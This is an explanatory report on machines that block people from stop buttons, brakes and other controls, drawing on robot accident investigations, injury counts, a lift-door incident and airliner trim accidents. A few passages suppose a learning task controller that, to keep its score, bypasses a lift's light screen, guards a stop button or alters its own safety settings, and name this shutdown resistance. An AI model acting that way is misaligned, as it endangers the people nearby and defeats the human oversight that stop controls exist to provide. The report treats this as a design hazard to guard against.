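# Physical harm when machines interfere with human control devices

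## What does it mean for a machine to interfere with a human control?

A worker at an assembly bench sees a part jam in its fixture and reaches across for the stop button. A robot arm at the same bench keeps moving a bracket from one tray to another, and its elbow arrives above the button at about the same moment as the worker's hand. The elbow knocks the hand away or traps it against the bench before the worker can press the button. Nobody programmed the arm to guard the button, and its program contains no instructions about the button or the worker.

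A machine interferes with a human control when its own behaviour prevents a person from reaching a control device, operating it, or getting the effect it should have. A control device is anything a person uses to command or stop a machine, such as a stop button, a hand-held controller, a brake or a steering wheel. Any resulting harm is incidental when it is a by-product of what the machine is doing and not its aim. The problem is older than robots and also arises with lift doors and car steering, which provide some of the clearest rules and one very well documented case.

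### The controls and what lies behind them

OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter in the US workplace safety agency's technical manual, divides a robot system into the arm, the control system, the tool at the end of the arm and the teach pendant. A trained worker uses the pendant, a hand-held unit, to move the arm through a task and record it, sometimes while standing within the arm's reach. The pendant often has an enabling device, a switch that allows motion only while the worker holds it in its middle position. The 2025 edition of *Robotics — Safety requirements*, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), does not count a hand-held unit that only displays readings as a pendant, because such a unit cannot move or actuate anything.

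A robot also has an emergency stop and a switch that selects between automatic mode and the slower manual modes. The German accident insurers' guide, DGUV's *Industrial robots*, shows this switch on a control desk in one example and on a pendant in another. When a worker steers the arm by hand, for example to guide a heavy box onto a truck, the arm moves only while the worker keeps another control pressed.

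These devices connect to two systems with different jobs. One is the task controller, the software that determines what the machine does to get its work done. In most factories it runs a fixed program. The OPC Foundation, an industry body that publishes data standards for automation, describes "task control" as the engine that loads and runs the robot's tasks. A task controller can also be an AI model. OSHA notes that advances in artificial intelligence let a robot system change its own programming in response to its sensors.

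The safety-related control system consists of the circuits and software that carry out safety functions, such as halting the arm when someone presses the emergency stop or walks through a light beam. Engineers build and test it to a stated reliability, expressed as a performance level from "a" (lowest) to "e" (highest). According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm that has tabulated the 2025 requirements, the default for an emergency stop is level c. A protective stop, the automatic kind that a light beam triggers, has a higher default of level d. One common design is a "category 3" architecture, in which, according to the robot maker Universal Robots, no single fault can cause the loss of the safety function.

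*ISO 13849-1,2 Safety of Machinery*, a summary by the component maker ReeR Safety, explains that the safety-related parts may be separate from the machine's ordinary control system or an integral part of it. An emergency stop is supposed to halt the machine whatever the task controller was doing, but an "off" command on a phone app may only be a request to the task controller. A person in a hurry will not know which one they are using.

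### What makes an application collaborative

For most of their history, industrial robots worked behind fences. Opening the gate stopped the robot, and the operator's controls were outside, so a person using the controls did not normally share a space with a moving robot.

A collaborative application removes that separation. ISO defines a collaborative task as a part of the robot's sequence in which the robot and operator are both within the same safeguarded space, and a collaborative application as one that contains at least one such task. The term "collaborative robots" is common, and NIOSH, the US research institute for occupational safety, uses it in *Robotics in the Workplace* for a category that includes powered exoskeletons and robots that roam the workplace. ISO deliberately avoids the term. ISO reasons that only an application can be developed and verified as collaborative, since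 the same arm may carry a padded gripper in one plant and a blade in the next. Similarly, OSHA says that a small robot with a payload of three kilograms looks harmless but can still do very dangerous work.

Sharing a space with a robot safely takes special measures. Sensors can slow or stop the robot as a person comes near, or the designer can allow contact but limit its force and pressure. These measures deal with a person being close to the robot. Someone who is close because they are trying to stop it is a somewhat different case, since they may push back or keep reaching instead of withdrawing.

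The ISO standard is also limited to workplaces that exclude the public. It leaves out consumer products and service robots that the public can approach.

### Four kinds of interference

The bench robot shows the simplest kind of interference, in which the machine's body is in the way, as when someone has to reach past a turning mixer for a switch at the back. Another example occurred early in 2026 at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, where a humanoid robot that dances for diners began sweeping plates and chopsticks off a table. *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao hot pot* (Ngo, 2026) describes one employee grabbing the robot from behind while trying to get at its control app. Two colleagues helped, and all three had to duck the robot's swinging arms. The damage was limited to some spilled sauce, but the employee with the app had to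 do something fiddly on a screen while dodging the arms. A machine can make a control unusable in this way without touching it.

A person and a machine can also drive the same mechanism in opposite directions, as when a car steers itself along its lane while the driver turns the wheel the other way. *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) requires that the driver's steering input override the system during an automatic lane change. The effort needed must not exceed 50 newtons, roughly the force it takes to hold up a five-kilogram bag. The same limit applies to emergency steering, so the driver can overrule the car by hand even when it is swerving by itself to avoid a likely collision. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) extends the principle to a broader class of driver assistance, which must never limit the driver's ability to intervene through the brake, accelerator, transmission or steering.

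A third possibility is that the person gives the command and nothing happens, as with a television remote that has a flat battery. SFist's *Viral Video of Dancing Robot Going Nuts In Restaurant Was From Cupertino* (2026) reports that one of the three employees in the restaurant repeatedly tried to shut the robot off through the app. The published accounts do not make clear whether commands went out and had no effect or the employee never managed to send one. eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying* (2026) suggests that the staff did not know how to use the robot's kill switch or did not know it had one, which would be a failure of training rather than interference.

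Some controls are disabled deliberately. Robot engineers use a principle called single point of control, which means that when a worker starts motion from one control station, no other station can command the robot. If a colleague presses "start" at the main panel while a programmer stands beside the arm, the robot is designed not to respond. A surprising response is also not always interference, because the machine may be following the command correctly. OSHA describes a common confusion in which a worker commands a move to the left and the arm goes right, because the robot hangs overhead and its left is not the worker's.

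In the last kind of interference, a person approaches a machine that they believe has stopped, and it moves again. For example, someone clearing a paper jam may feel the rollers turn. OSHA describes an accident in which a service worker wiped the reflector of a light-beam sensor while a robot system was in automatic mode. Dirt on the reflector had apparently been keeping the robot still. With the reflector clean, the sensor gave its normal signal, and the robot resumed its programmed path and struck the worker. In another accident, a maintenance worker was servicing an assembly robot when a colleague accidentally tripped the power switch, and the robot's arm hit the worker's hand. OSHA says that switching on the power should never by itself produce movement.

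This kind is hard to guard against because a motionless robot gives few clues about its state. In some collaborative applications, the arm halts when a person enters the workspace but its motors stay powered, and it resumes by itself once the sensors confirm that everyone has left. This saves time and wear, but a person a metre away can't tell by looking whether the robot is stopped or waiting to resume.

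### Three causes that look alike from outside

On 21 February 2020, a lift door in an apartment building in Duncan, British Columbia, closed on a young child's hand and bruised two fingers. The provincial regulator, Technical Safety BC, investigated. Its *Incident Summary #II-983834-2020* is useful because it describes two different causes of interference in the same door.

The door had a light screen, a row of beams across the opening. The door stays open while anything blocks the beams, so a person in the doorway can use the screen as a control device by putting out a hand. This works only for a set time. After that the lift goes into nudging mode, in which the controller bypasses the light screen, sounds a buzzer and closes the door with limited force. The designers deliberately gave the machine priority over a person who blocks the door for too long, presumably so that one passenger cannot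 hold up a whole building. Corada's *A4.10 Elevators*, which reproduces older guidance to the US accessibility standards, describes the same arrangement. An obstructed door must stay open for 20 seconds and may then begin to close, though in a lift built to the 1990 safety code a firm enough push on the door's edge could still stop it.

In Duncan, the lift had lost its programmed door times. The normal waiting time and the delay before nudging were both zero, so the door opened fully and immediately began closing in nudging mode. The child had just stepped in and turned to reach back towards a parent on the landing. The parent pressed the call button several times before the door reopened. Investigators found that the door otherwise met the code. It closed at 45 feet per minute with about 3 joules of kinetic energy, below the nudging-mode limit of 3.5, and its ordinary closing force was 25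 pounds, below the limit of 30. The regulator concluded that the lost times were probably the main cause and that nudging at full speed may have contributed.

So a fault triggered a designed behaviour. A hand between the closing edges would feel the same thing whether or not the door had waited its 20 seconds.

The remaining cause is an agent that acts to keep going. Suppose a learning system ran the lift and its makers scored it on passengers delivered per hour. It might discover that bypassing the light screen early raises its score, because a person holding the door delays the lift. It would then interfere with that person even though no part had failed and no engineer had chosen the behaviour. It could also learn to interfere with a stop button, since a stopped lift delivers no passengers. Researchers call such behaviour in AI systems shutdown resistance, and experiments can test whether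 present-day agents show it.

People who see a machine only from the outside often guess wrong about why it interferes. The Cupertino robot looked broken, and headline writers described it as losing control or going haywire. Haidilao told NBC News that the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control" but was performing a preprogrammed routine, and that staff had moved it closer to a table than usual at a guest's request. ABC7 News' *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026) adds employees' explanation that someone had ordered the high-energy dance by accident. These accounts are consistent. A human mistake started the trouble, but the routine then seems to have kept running as written while three people held on to the machine, which would make the design the cause of the interference.

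A September 2026 clip from a Russian electronics store, in which a humanoid robot appears to kick a man who had pushed it, is harder to interpret. Ameesha S (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Attacks Man After Being Pushed At Russian Electronics Store*, reports that some viewers saw self-defence, while others asked whether somebody was operating the robot remotely. A legged robot also has to throw out a foot to keep its balance after a shove, which might look like a kick. Investigators would need the robot's logs or its operator's account to determine which explanation is right.

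The harm is incidental whatever causes the interference. A lift that has lost its timers has no goal involving the child, and a nudging door exists to get the lift moving. An agent can be more confusing because it may interfere on purpose, moving its arm over the button to keep it from being pressed. But if the arm crushes a worker's finger on the way, the injury does nothing to further that goal, and the agent would have done equally well had the worker been slow or absent. A designer therefore cannot assume that people are safe because the machine has no wish to hurt them.

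Faults and priority rules, however, need different remedies. Engineers address faults with better components, duplicated circuits and regular inspection, and use performance levels to measure how well they have done. None of that helps with a priority rule, because a door designed to nudge will still nudge when every part works, so the designer has to change the rule or make its consequences less severe. The mechanic in Duncan reset the two timers, which dealt with the fault, and cut the nudging speed from 45 to 18 feet per minute, which changed the design. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so the slower door carries about half a joule instead of three.

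Neither remedy is enough when the machine is an agent. Extra reliability doesn't help because nothing has failed, and a designer who forbids one way of defeating the stop may leave others open. The designer therefore needs to know whether the task controller can affect the safety-related control system at all, including the settings that determine when that system acts. Robot users already have a modest tool for checking those settings. OSHA describes employers using checksums, short codes that change whenever a setting changes, to see whether anyone has altered a robot's safety parameters since the last inspection. The practice developed in response to human tampering and error, but a checksum would also change if the task controller altered a setting.

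## What do injury records show about people hurt at robots and their controls?

No injury database has a field for whether a machine interfered with a control, so the evidence comes from general counts of injuries involving robots and from a much smaller number of accidents that investigators described in detail. The counts give an idea of how often robots hurt people and what those people were doing at the time. Nearly all the evidence about what happened at the controls comes from the individual accident reports.

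### Three American counts

Layne (2023), *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, used the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles from death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and other documents. The census had no code for robots, so Layne searched the written descriptions for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", and read each match to confirm that a robot was involved. The search found 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32, a robot moving under its own power made direct contact with the person who died, and 24 happened during maintenance. Seventeen of the maintenance descriptions specify the job, and in 12 it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or tracing a fault. People doing those jobs approach a machine that has stopped or is behaving oddly, and they may not know what it will do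 next.

Layne treats the maintenance figure as a minimum because many descriptions have too little detail to show whether maintenance was involved. Maintenance comes up in 8 of the 19 deaths before 2005 and in 16 of the 22 later deaths, which were also described more fully. The true proportion for the whole period may therefore be closer to three quarters than to the recorded 59%.

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identified 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022. Of these, 54 involved stationary robots and mainly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and mostly caused leg and foot fractures. Pinching and pinning were among the most common mechanisms in OSHA's data, according to *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*.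 Sanders and colleagues call for guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single hand or foot, which would matter to someone reaching across a robot's path to press a button.

The largest count comes from insurance claims. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) searched the state insurer's files by keyword and found 2,399 claims. The insurer covers about two thirds of Ohio's workers. Three reviewers read each claim and accepted 1,076 as robot-related.

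Most of these injuries were minor. In 85% of the claims, the worker needed only medical treatment or missed no more than a week, and the median cost was $532. The claims still cost $8.3 million in total, about half of it for six people whose injuries left them permanently unable to work. Contact with objects and equipment accounted for 58% of the claims. In that group, an object struck the worker in 301 cases, the worker ran into an object in 165, and something caught or squeezed the worker in 144. Strains and overexertion, for example from lifting robot parts, made up 21% of the claims, and falls, slips and trips made up 11%. "Robot-related" claims can therefore include sore backs, and in 202 cases the robot's power was off.

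Claims fell by 51% over the two decades. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards helped, including guidance on collaborative applications that appeared in 2012 and 2016. This is plausible, but they lacked reliable employee numbers to calculate rates, and they report no test of whether claims fell faster after the guidance appeared. Ohio's factories were presumably adding robots throughout, in which case injuries per robot fell by more than half. Claims in manufacturing dropped from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020, but a little of that drop may reflect injuries being recorded under services instead. Of the claims listed under services, 98 came from temporary workers whom agencies had placed in manufacturing.

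Figures from other countries are hard to compare with these. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured robot operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, or 27 to 49 a year, all but 14 of them in manufacturing. Ohio alone averaged 54 claims a year, probably because its insurer's files include so many minor injuries. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) reviews 36 accidents in Sweden. Fifteen happened during repair, programming or setup and 14 during normal operation, so the link with maintenance is not new or limited to the United States. It also describes four early deaths in Japan. In one, a worker restarted a robot before getting clear of it, and in another, someone started a welding robot while a colleague was still within its reach.

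### The "collaborative" label in the Ohio claims

Suresh and colleagues class 75.7% of their claims as collaborative. A reader could easily take this to mean that three quarters of the injuries came from modern force-limited robots working beside people, especially since the abstract refers to "robotic arms for collaborative applications".

The coding does not reliably identify injuries from collaborative robots, because the reviewers counted a case as collaborative if it involved an application such as assembly, material handling, quality inspection or welding. Car makers were using robots for welding and material handling decades ago, mostly behind fences. The claims also begin in 2001, more than ten years before the American robot safety standard included any guidance on collaborative arms.

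Reviewers could establish that the robot was outside a cage in only 336 of the 1,076 claims. Even if all 336 were labeled collaborative, the robot was caged or might have been caged in at least 479 of the 815 collaborative claims. The "collaborative" label seems to mean only that the worker was doing a job with or around a robot, so neither the number of these claims nor a change in that number measures how safe force-limited robots are.

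### Machines that started again

The Fatality Assessment and Control Evaluation (FACE) programme, in which NIOSH and several states investigate individual deaths at work, provides more detail. The most relevant case occurred in December 2015 at a water-bottling plant in Washington State that used driverless forklifts. The forklifts stopped and sounded an alarm whenever their sensors detected an obstacle. Strips of plastic wrap often tore off the pallets, stuck to the forks and set off the sensors, so workers routinely cleared them away.

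The Washington State FACE Program's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018) describes a forklift that resumed work as soon as an obstacle was gone if only its sensors had stopped it, but had to be reset by hand if a worker had triggered the emergency stop. Investigators believe that a 45-year-old dock coordinator bent or knelt under the raised forks to pull out a strip of plastic without first using the emergency stop. The forks came down and crushed him against the vehicle. A colleague saw him slumped over the vehicle, which started to move again before the colleague reached the emergency stop.

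Pulling out the plastic restarted the machine, so a worker could start it without knowing. The manufacturer's manual told workers to trigger the emergency stop first, but they had to remember to do this every time. According to Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication, the plant later bought long-handled cutters for removing the strips. The cutters keep people out from under the forks but don't prevent the automatic restart.

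Almost the same accident had happened nearly twenty years earlier, in March 1996. A palletizer, a machine that stacks cases of soft drinks on pallets, shut down because a ball of cellophane was blocking one of its light sensors. MN FACE's *Worker Dies After Being Crushed By A Soft Drink Palletizer Lift* (1996) recounts how the operator left the machine in automatic mode, unhooked two safety chains and climbed in under the lift. When he removed the cellophane, the 2,000-pound lift came down on him. Opening a gate elsewhere on the machine would have shut it down, but the chains had no switch to do this. The Minnesota investigators concluded that the emergency stop might have saved him if it kept the machine stopped until someone restarted it from outside.

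Both machines restarted as designed, but the Washington investigators recommended training workers to follow the procedure. That advice is useful to an employer who already owns the machines, though it does not remove the hazard.

Another person can also restart the robot. SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock*, on a safety-information website, describes the death of an 18-year-old maintenance worker in December 2024. Sensors at the entrance of a robot enclosure stopped the robot when he went in to clean another sensor. A co-worker who did not know he was inside then reset the machine from the control panel. The safeguard had worked, but the worker could not keep the robot stopped once someone outside pressed reset.

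### Controls that did not free the person

In July 1984 a 34-year-old die-cast operator entered the working area of a hydraulic robot, perhaps to blow scrap metal off the floor with an air hose. The back of the robot pinned him against a steel "safety pole" installed to restrain the arm if it moved erratically. According to NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*, the robot stalled against his body and kept pressing on his chest. A man at the next machine heard the air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before he went to look.

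Co-workers tried to move the robot off the trapped man with its teach pendant but couldn't. Someone fetched a second pendant from another robot, and the director of manufacturing used it to free him. He died in hospital five days later.

This is the clearest case in the American reports of people using a control on a robot that was hurting someone and getting no result. Neither NIOSH nor Sanderson and colleagues explain why the first pendant failed. A broken switch, a wrong mode setting or unfamiliarity with the pendant would have looked much the same to the people holding it. The delay may not have changed the outcome, since the man had probably been under pressure for ten minutes or more before anyone found him.

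A stop button might not have helped much, because the robot had already stalled and the man needed it to back away. Sanderson and colleagues recognized this at the time and proposed software that would reverse the robot's motion when it met an obstruction. They noted that one American manufacturer had already developed such a system. The man's X-rays showed no broken bones, and the coroner saw no outward sign of crushing. The Minnesota palletizer's lift similarly jammed on top of the operator until the motor overloaded, and the operator died of asphyxiation. In both accidents, the machine did at least some of the harm after it had stopped moving.

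In June 1999, a maintenance worker at a Nebraska meat-packing plant was repairing a conveyor on an upper level. He had turned off the conveyor but not the automated storage system it belonged to. Distance was part of the difficulty, because the system's power shutoff was on the level below. A 23-year-old colleague who had come to watch stepped onto a neighbouring conveyor, and his foot broke a light beam meant to signal that a box was ready for collection. A robotic platform weighing about 300 pounds descended and struck him on the head.

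Nebraska FACE's *Machine Operator Crushed by Robotic Platform* (1999) describes the rescue. The maintenance worker went down to the lower level to cut the power but could not get the platform to go back up. Others tried to lift it by hand and could not. It moved off the operator only when someone cycled the main controls, and he then fell about 15 feet to a concrete floor, although colleagues tried to hold him. The coroner thought he had most likely died before the fall, so a nearer shutoff would probably not have saved him once the platform had struck. For someone trapped without fatal injuries, the delay and the fall could have mattered a great deal.

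### Stops in the wrong place

One of the Ohio claims is very close to this report's subject. An employee working on an automated guided vehicle, a driverless cart, reached underneath it for a safety switch, and the wheel moved and ran over his hand. Suresh and colleagues mention the case only to illustrate their coding. They coded it as "mobile", "autonomous", "uncaged" and "powered".

The published description does not say what the switch did or why the wheel turned. The man may have been hurt while trying to stop a moving cart, or while resetting a stationary one, in which case touching the switch could have started it moving. Either way, he had to put his hand next to a wheel to use a safety device.

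In 1992, a computer-controlled pallet stacker killed a supervisor at a Virginia cigarette warehouse. The machine weighed 36,000 pounds and ran along the aisles at about walking pace. Pressure-sensitive bumpers stopped it on contact, but they covered only its front and back, leaving its sides unprotected. NIOSH's *Warehouse Supervisor Dies After Being Caught Between a Pallet Stacking Machine* reconstructs how the machine caught him in the gap of about seven inches between its frame and a steel upright. It dragged him several feet and stopped only when part of his body touched a bumper. Nobody saw it happen, and he probably didn't have time to reach for anything.

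A control within reach can also be activated by accident. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, by Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, describes an operator who wore the remote control for a demolition robot at his waist. While moving the robot's power cable, he bumped the control against the machine, which moved and pinned him against a wall. The robot was following a command, so this was not interference in the sense used here. Although he had the control on his body throughout, he lost consciousness and co-workers had to pry him free, according to Claims Journal.

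### What the injury records leave out

Coders classify an accident by the object that caused the injury and by the type of event. If the 1984 death happened today, they would probably file it under a heading such as "caught in running equipment or machinery", and neither the air hose nor the two pendants would appear in the code. The written description might not mention them either, because descriptions in the Ohio files are only one to three sentences long. The reviewers of those files recorded whether the robot was mobile, collaborative, caged and powered, but they had no category for whether a stop was within reach, whether anyone tried to use it or whether it worked.

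Robot accidents are hard to find in injury records. A keyword search for "robot" in OSHA's *Accident Search Results* brings up several recent deaths, including one in February 2024 in which a robot arm crushed an employee, but it also brings up false matches, such as an entry titled "Employee Dies Of Natural Causes". Layne dealt with false matches by reading the descriptions, as did Suresh and colleagues. Accidents were harder to find when the description didn't include the word "robot", and both studies expect that their totals are too low. The Ohio data also omit most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves and probably include some of the heaviest users of robots.

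Much about the earliest known American case remained unclear even after a lawsuit. Robert Williams, aged 25, died in January 1979 at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, where a five-storey automated system stored and fetched castings. The Michigan Daily's *Family of robot victim wins suit* (1983) reports testimony that the system had apparently been miscounting the parts on its shelves, so someone asked Williams to climb up and get them. An arm on one of the system's one-ton carts hit him in the head. Layne says the robot kept working and 30 minutes passed before anyone found him.

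A jury awarded Williams's family $10 million against a division of Litton, the system's maker, and Litton later settled for less. Justice Levin (1989), in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, refers to a "malfunctioning robotic machine". The malfunction may have been only the wrong counts, in which case the arm that killed Williams was working normally. Litton denied that its equipment was at fault and argued that Ford had agreed to keep employees out of the storage area unless the lock-out system, which was meant to keep the machinery off, was on. The judgment does not establish why the arm was moving. In 1986, Sanderson and colleagues called the 1984 death the first publicly documented one in the country, although the press had covered the Williams verdict three years earlier. Perhaps they did not consider an automated storage system a robot.

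The reports give the most evidence about machines that move again after people think they have stopped, as the forklift and the palletizer did. Layne's figures suggest that this is a common way to die at a robot, but they don't show how common, because a maintenance death may not involve a restart. Commands that have no effect are much rarer in the record. The 1984 pendant is known only because investigators visited the plant and interviewed the people who had been there, which nobody does for a typical compensation claim. The Ohio cart is only a possible example of a machine whose body keeps someone from a control.

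None of these cases clearly shows a person and a robot driving the same mechanism in opposite directions. The Nebraska workers did push against the platform, but they were trying to lift a weight and were not holding a control. Aircraft accidents provide much better evidence of this kind of conflict, because flight recorders can preserve what the pilot and the automation each did.

The detailed reports also don't describe a machine that acted to avoid being stopped. The forklift, the palletizer and the 1984 robot were all carrying out programmed routines, so these cases can't show how often a machine with more freedom to choose its actions would get in someone's way. The databases also include only people who were hurt, so they leave out a worker who reaches the stop button in time and has no claim to file. The struggle with the dancing robot in Cupertino ended in spilled sauce, so it would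 not have been included in any of the three counts.

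## What happened when automation worked against its operator?

Two surfaces on an airliner's tail control whether its nose points up or down. The elevators are flaps that move with the pilot's control column. They are hinged to the horizontal stabiliser, a much larger surface that tilts slowly and sets the angle the aircraft holds when nobody is pushing or pulling the column. Pilots call this adjustment trim. In the accidents at Nagoya in 1994 and on the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, pilots moved the elevators one way while software tilted the stabiliser the other way, and the stabiliser had the larger effect.

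### China Airlines 140

On the evening of 26 April 1994, an Airbus A300 from Taipei was approaching Nagoya, Japan, with the first officer flying by hand. At about 1,070 feet he accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which switches the automatic flight system to a mode for abandoning the landing and climbing. The aircraft hit the ground 100 seconds later. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) reconstructs those seconds from the flight recorders.

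The engines gained thrust and the aircraft levelled off above its descent path. The captain pointed out the mistake and told the first officer to disengage the mode. Thirteen seconds after the lever moved, both autopilots came on. The Commission could not establish which pilot engaged them, but thought the crew may have hoped the autopilots would bring the aircraft back down to its path. But the system was still in go-around mode, so the autopilots flew a climb.

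The first officer was already pushing the column forward, and the captain told him to push it down. The A300's override for this situation mechanically disconnected the autopilot from the elevators when a pilot pushed hard enough, so the elevators moved nose-down. But the override did not extend to the stabiliser, which the autopilot kept trimming to hold the climb. In about 18 seconds the stabiliser moved from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit. The recorder also picked up what sounded like the first officer using his trim switch three times, but the design disabled the switch whenever an autopilot was on.

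After about 30 seconds he disconnected the autopilots. They disengaged at once, but the stabiliser stayed where they had left it, and he told the captain, "I still cannot push it down." To prevent a stall, a protective function then added thrust, which pitched the nose up further. The captain took over and pushed the column all the way forward, but the aircraft kept climbing. He gave up the landing and increased thrust again. The nose rose past 50 degrees, the aircraft stalled, and it crashed beside the runway. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died and the other seven were seriously injured.

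The Commission criticised the pilots for poor coordination and for the captain's late takeover. The pilots knew that the aircraft was in go-around mode, since the captain said so several times, but they apparently did not know how to leave that mode or that pushing against the autopilot would put the aircraft out of trim. The manual presented the override as protection against a malfunctioning autopilot and prohibited pilots from using it when the autopilot was working normally, but did not explain how to tell the difference.

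Nothing in the cockpit drew attention to the moving stabiliser either. An indicator and a pair of trim wheels showed its position, but the cockpit was dark and the pilots were looking elsewhere. Airbus had originally fitted an audible alarm, the "whooler", that warned of stabiliser movement in manual and automatic flight. British regulators complained that it sounded too much during automatic landings, so Airbus disabled it for all autopilot flight.

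In three earlier incidents, in 1985, 1989 and 1991, the crew had also worked the column against the automatic system until the aircraft was badly out of trim. After the 1985 incident, Airbus developed a change that made the autopilot disconnect when a pilot applied more than 15 kilograms of force to the column, except in go-around mode. In June 1993, Airbus offered a further modification that covered go-around mode above 400 feet, but classed it as "recommended" rather than "mandatory". China Airlines decided to install it whenever a flight control computer next needed repair, but none needed repair in the ten months before the crash. The Commission believes that the modification would have disconnected the autopilots and prevented the aircraft's dangerous condition.

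After the crash, China Airlines finished the work by 7 September 1994. The French authorities made it compulsory within 24 months, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed only 60 days. Below 400 feet, a pilot holding the column against a go-around could still drive the stabiliser the wrong way. American accident investigators therefore asked for an autopilot that disconnects at any altitude and in any mode. According to the aviation journalist Learmount, the Nagoya crash also finally prompted the FAA to review how pilots work with automated flight decks. Most pilots told the review team that they had learned to handle the automation on the job, which took about a year of airline flying.

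### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than its predecessor and mounted them higher and further forward. The US regulator, the FAA (2020), explains in *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* that near a stall these engines made the control column lighter to pull than the rules allow. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When the wing met the air at too steep an angle, MCAS trimmed the stabiliser nose-down, which made the column feel heavier. The original version used a single sensor to measure that angle.

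On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated by about 21 degrees. MCAS began to correct for a stall that was not happening. The crew had at most about thirteen minutes to respond, and they had several controls, each of which worked differently against MCAS.

The pilots' most direct way to counter MCAS was the electric trim switch, which stopped MCAS while they pressed it. Releasing the switch reset MCAS, which trimmed nose-down again five seconds later if the false reading persisted. Each command could move the stabiliser up to 2.5 degrees from its current position, at 0.27 degrees a second for about nine seconds. If the crew answered each command with a smaller correction, the trim would move further nose-down with every cycle. Lion Air's flight recorder shows that the first automatic command moved the trim from 6.1 to 3.8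 units, and the pilots' switch then brought it back only to 4.7.

Pulling back on the column raised the elevators, but the FAA found that after several MCAS commands the elevators alone could not counter the stabiliser. The 737's column also has cut-out switches that can interrupt the trim when a pilot moves the column against it, which should stop ordinary runaway trim. Pulling back could hardly have stopped MCAS this way, because MCAS had to trim nose-down when a pilot was pulling back near a stall.

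A pair of switches on the centre console could cut power to the trim motor and permanently stop MCAS. The crew on the aircraft's previous flight had used them and landed safely. The FAA concluded that an average crew with no knowledge of MCAS could work out what to do. The next crew did not, and all 189 people on board died. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators found Boeing had assumed pilots would respond correctly to a malfunction within three seconds, although they did not know the system existed. Boeing's simulator tests had never included repeated activations. The investigators also blamed maintenance and the pilots, but according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), they concluded that the design and certification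 of MCAS did not adequately account for the likelihood of losing control.

Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a revised procedure for runaway trim, as an interim measure. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, an entry in an online aviation safety library, attributes four successive nose-down commands to a false reading from the left sensor. The revised procedure had not prevented another crash, much as the written instruction to press the emergency stop had not protected the worker under the driverless forklift.

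Once pilots cut power to the trim motor, they have to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel. Because of concerns that the force needed to turn this wheel had contributed to the accidents, the FAA required an analysis and tests, including measurements of how much force pilots could apply to a mock-up. Boeing showed that the wheel met the rules up to the aircraft's maximum operating speed. That supports the design's certification, but it is weaker evidence about whether the two crews could have turned the wheel in the last minutes of their flights.

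The revised MCAS compares both sensors and stays inactive if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pressing the trim switch no longer allows it to act again. Boeing says pilots can always override MCAS's maximum command with the column. In November 2020, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) replaced the 2018 emergency order. Perhaps most importantly, the FAA now required that safe flight after a foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carried out a procedure.

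### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending false values. The autopilot disconnected and the crew received a stream of warnings, most of them spurious. Two minutes later, the flight control computers pitched the nose down.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, *In-flight upset* (2011), says that the command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were hurt, 12 of them seriously. Nine of the injured were crew. At least 60 passengers were seated with their seat belts undone. The aircraft dropped 650 feet before the pilots returned it to its cruising height. Less than three minutes after the first command, the computers pitched the nose down again, less severely,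 and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

A pilot's sidestick on an A330 sends signals to the flight control computers and has no separate mechanical path to the elevators, so pulling back could only give the computers another input to process alongside the false data. A button to disconnect the autopilot would not have helped, because the autopilot was already off. The command was so short that even a perfect override might have come too late to protect the people in the cabin.

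The A330's flight computers compared values from three sensors, whereas Boeing's original MCAS relied on one. If one of the values they were using strayed from the others, the computers ignored it and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well unless a second false spike arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, when the computers could use the bad value. The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours, so the design was within the accepted limits for a failure this serious. Airbus still rewrote the software that processes the sensor values, and the maker of the air data unit set out to improve the unit's fault detection.

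### When an autopilot has to let go

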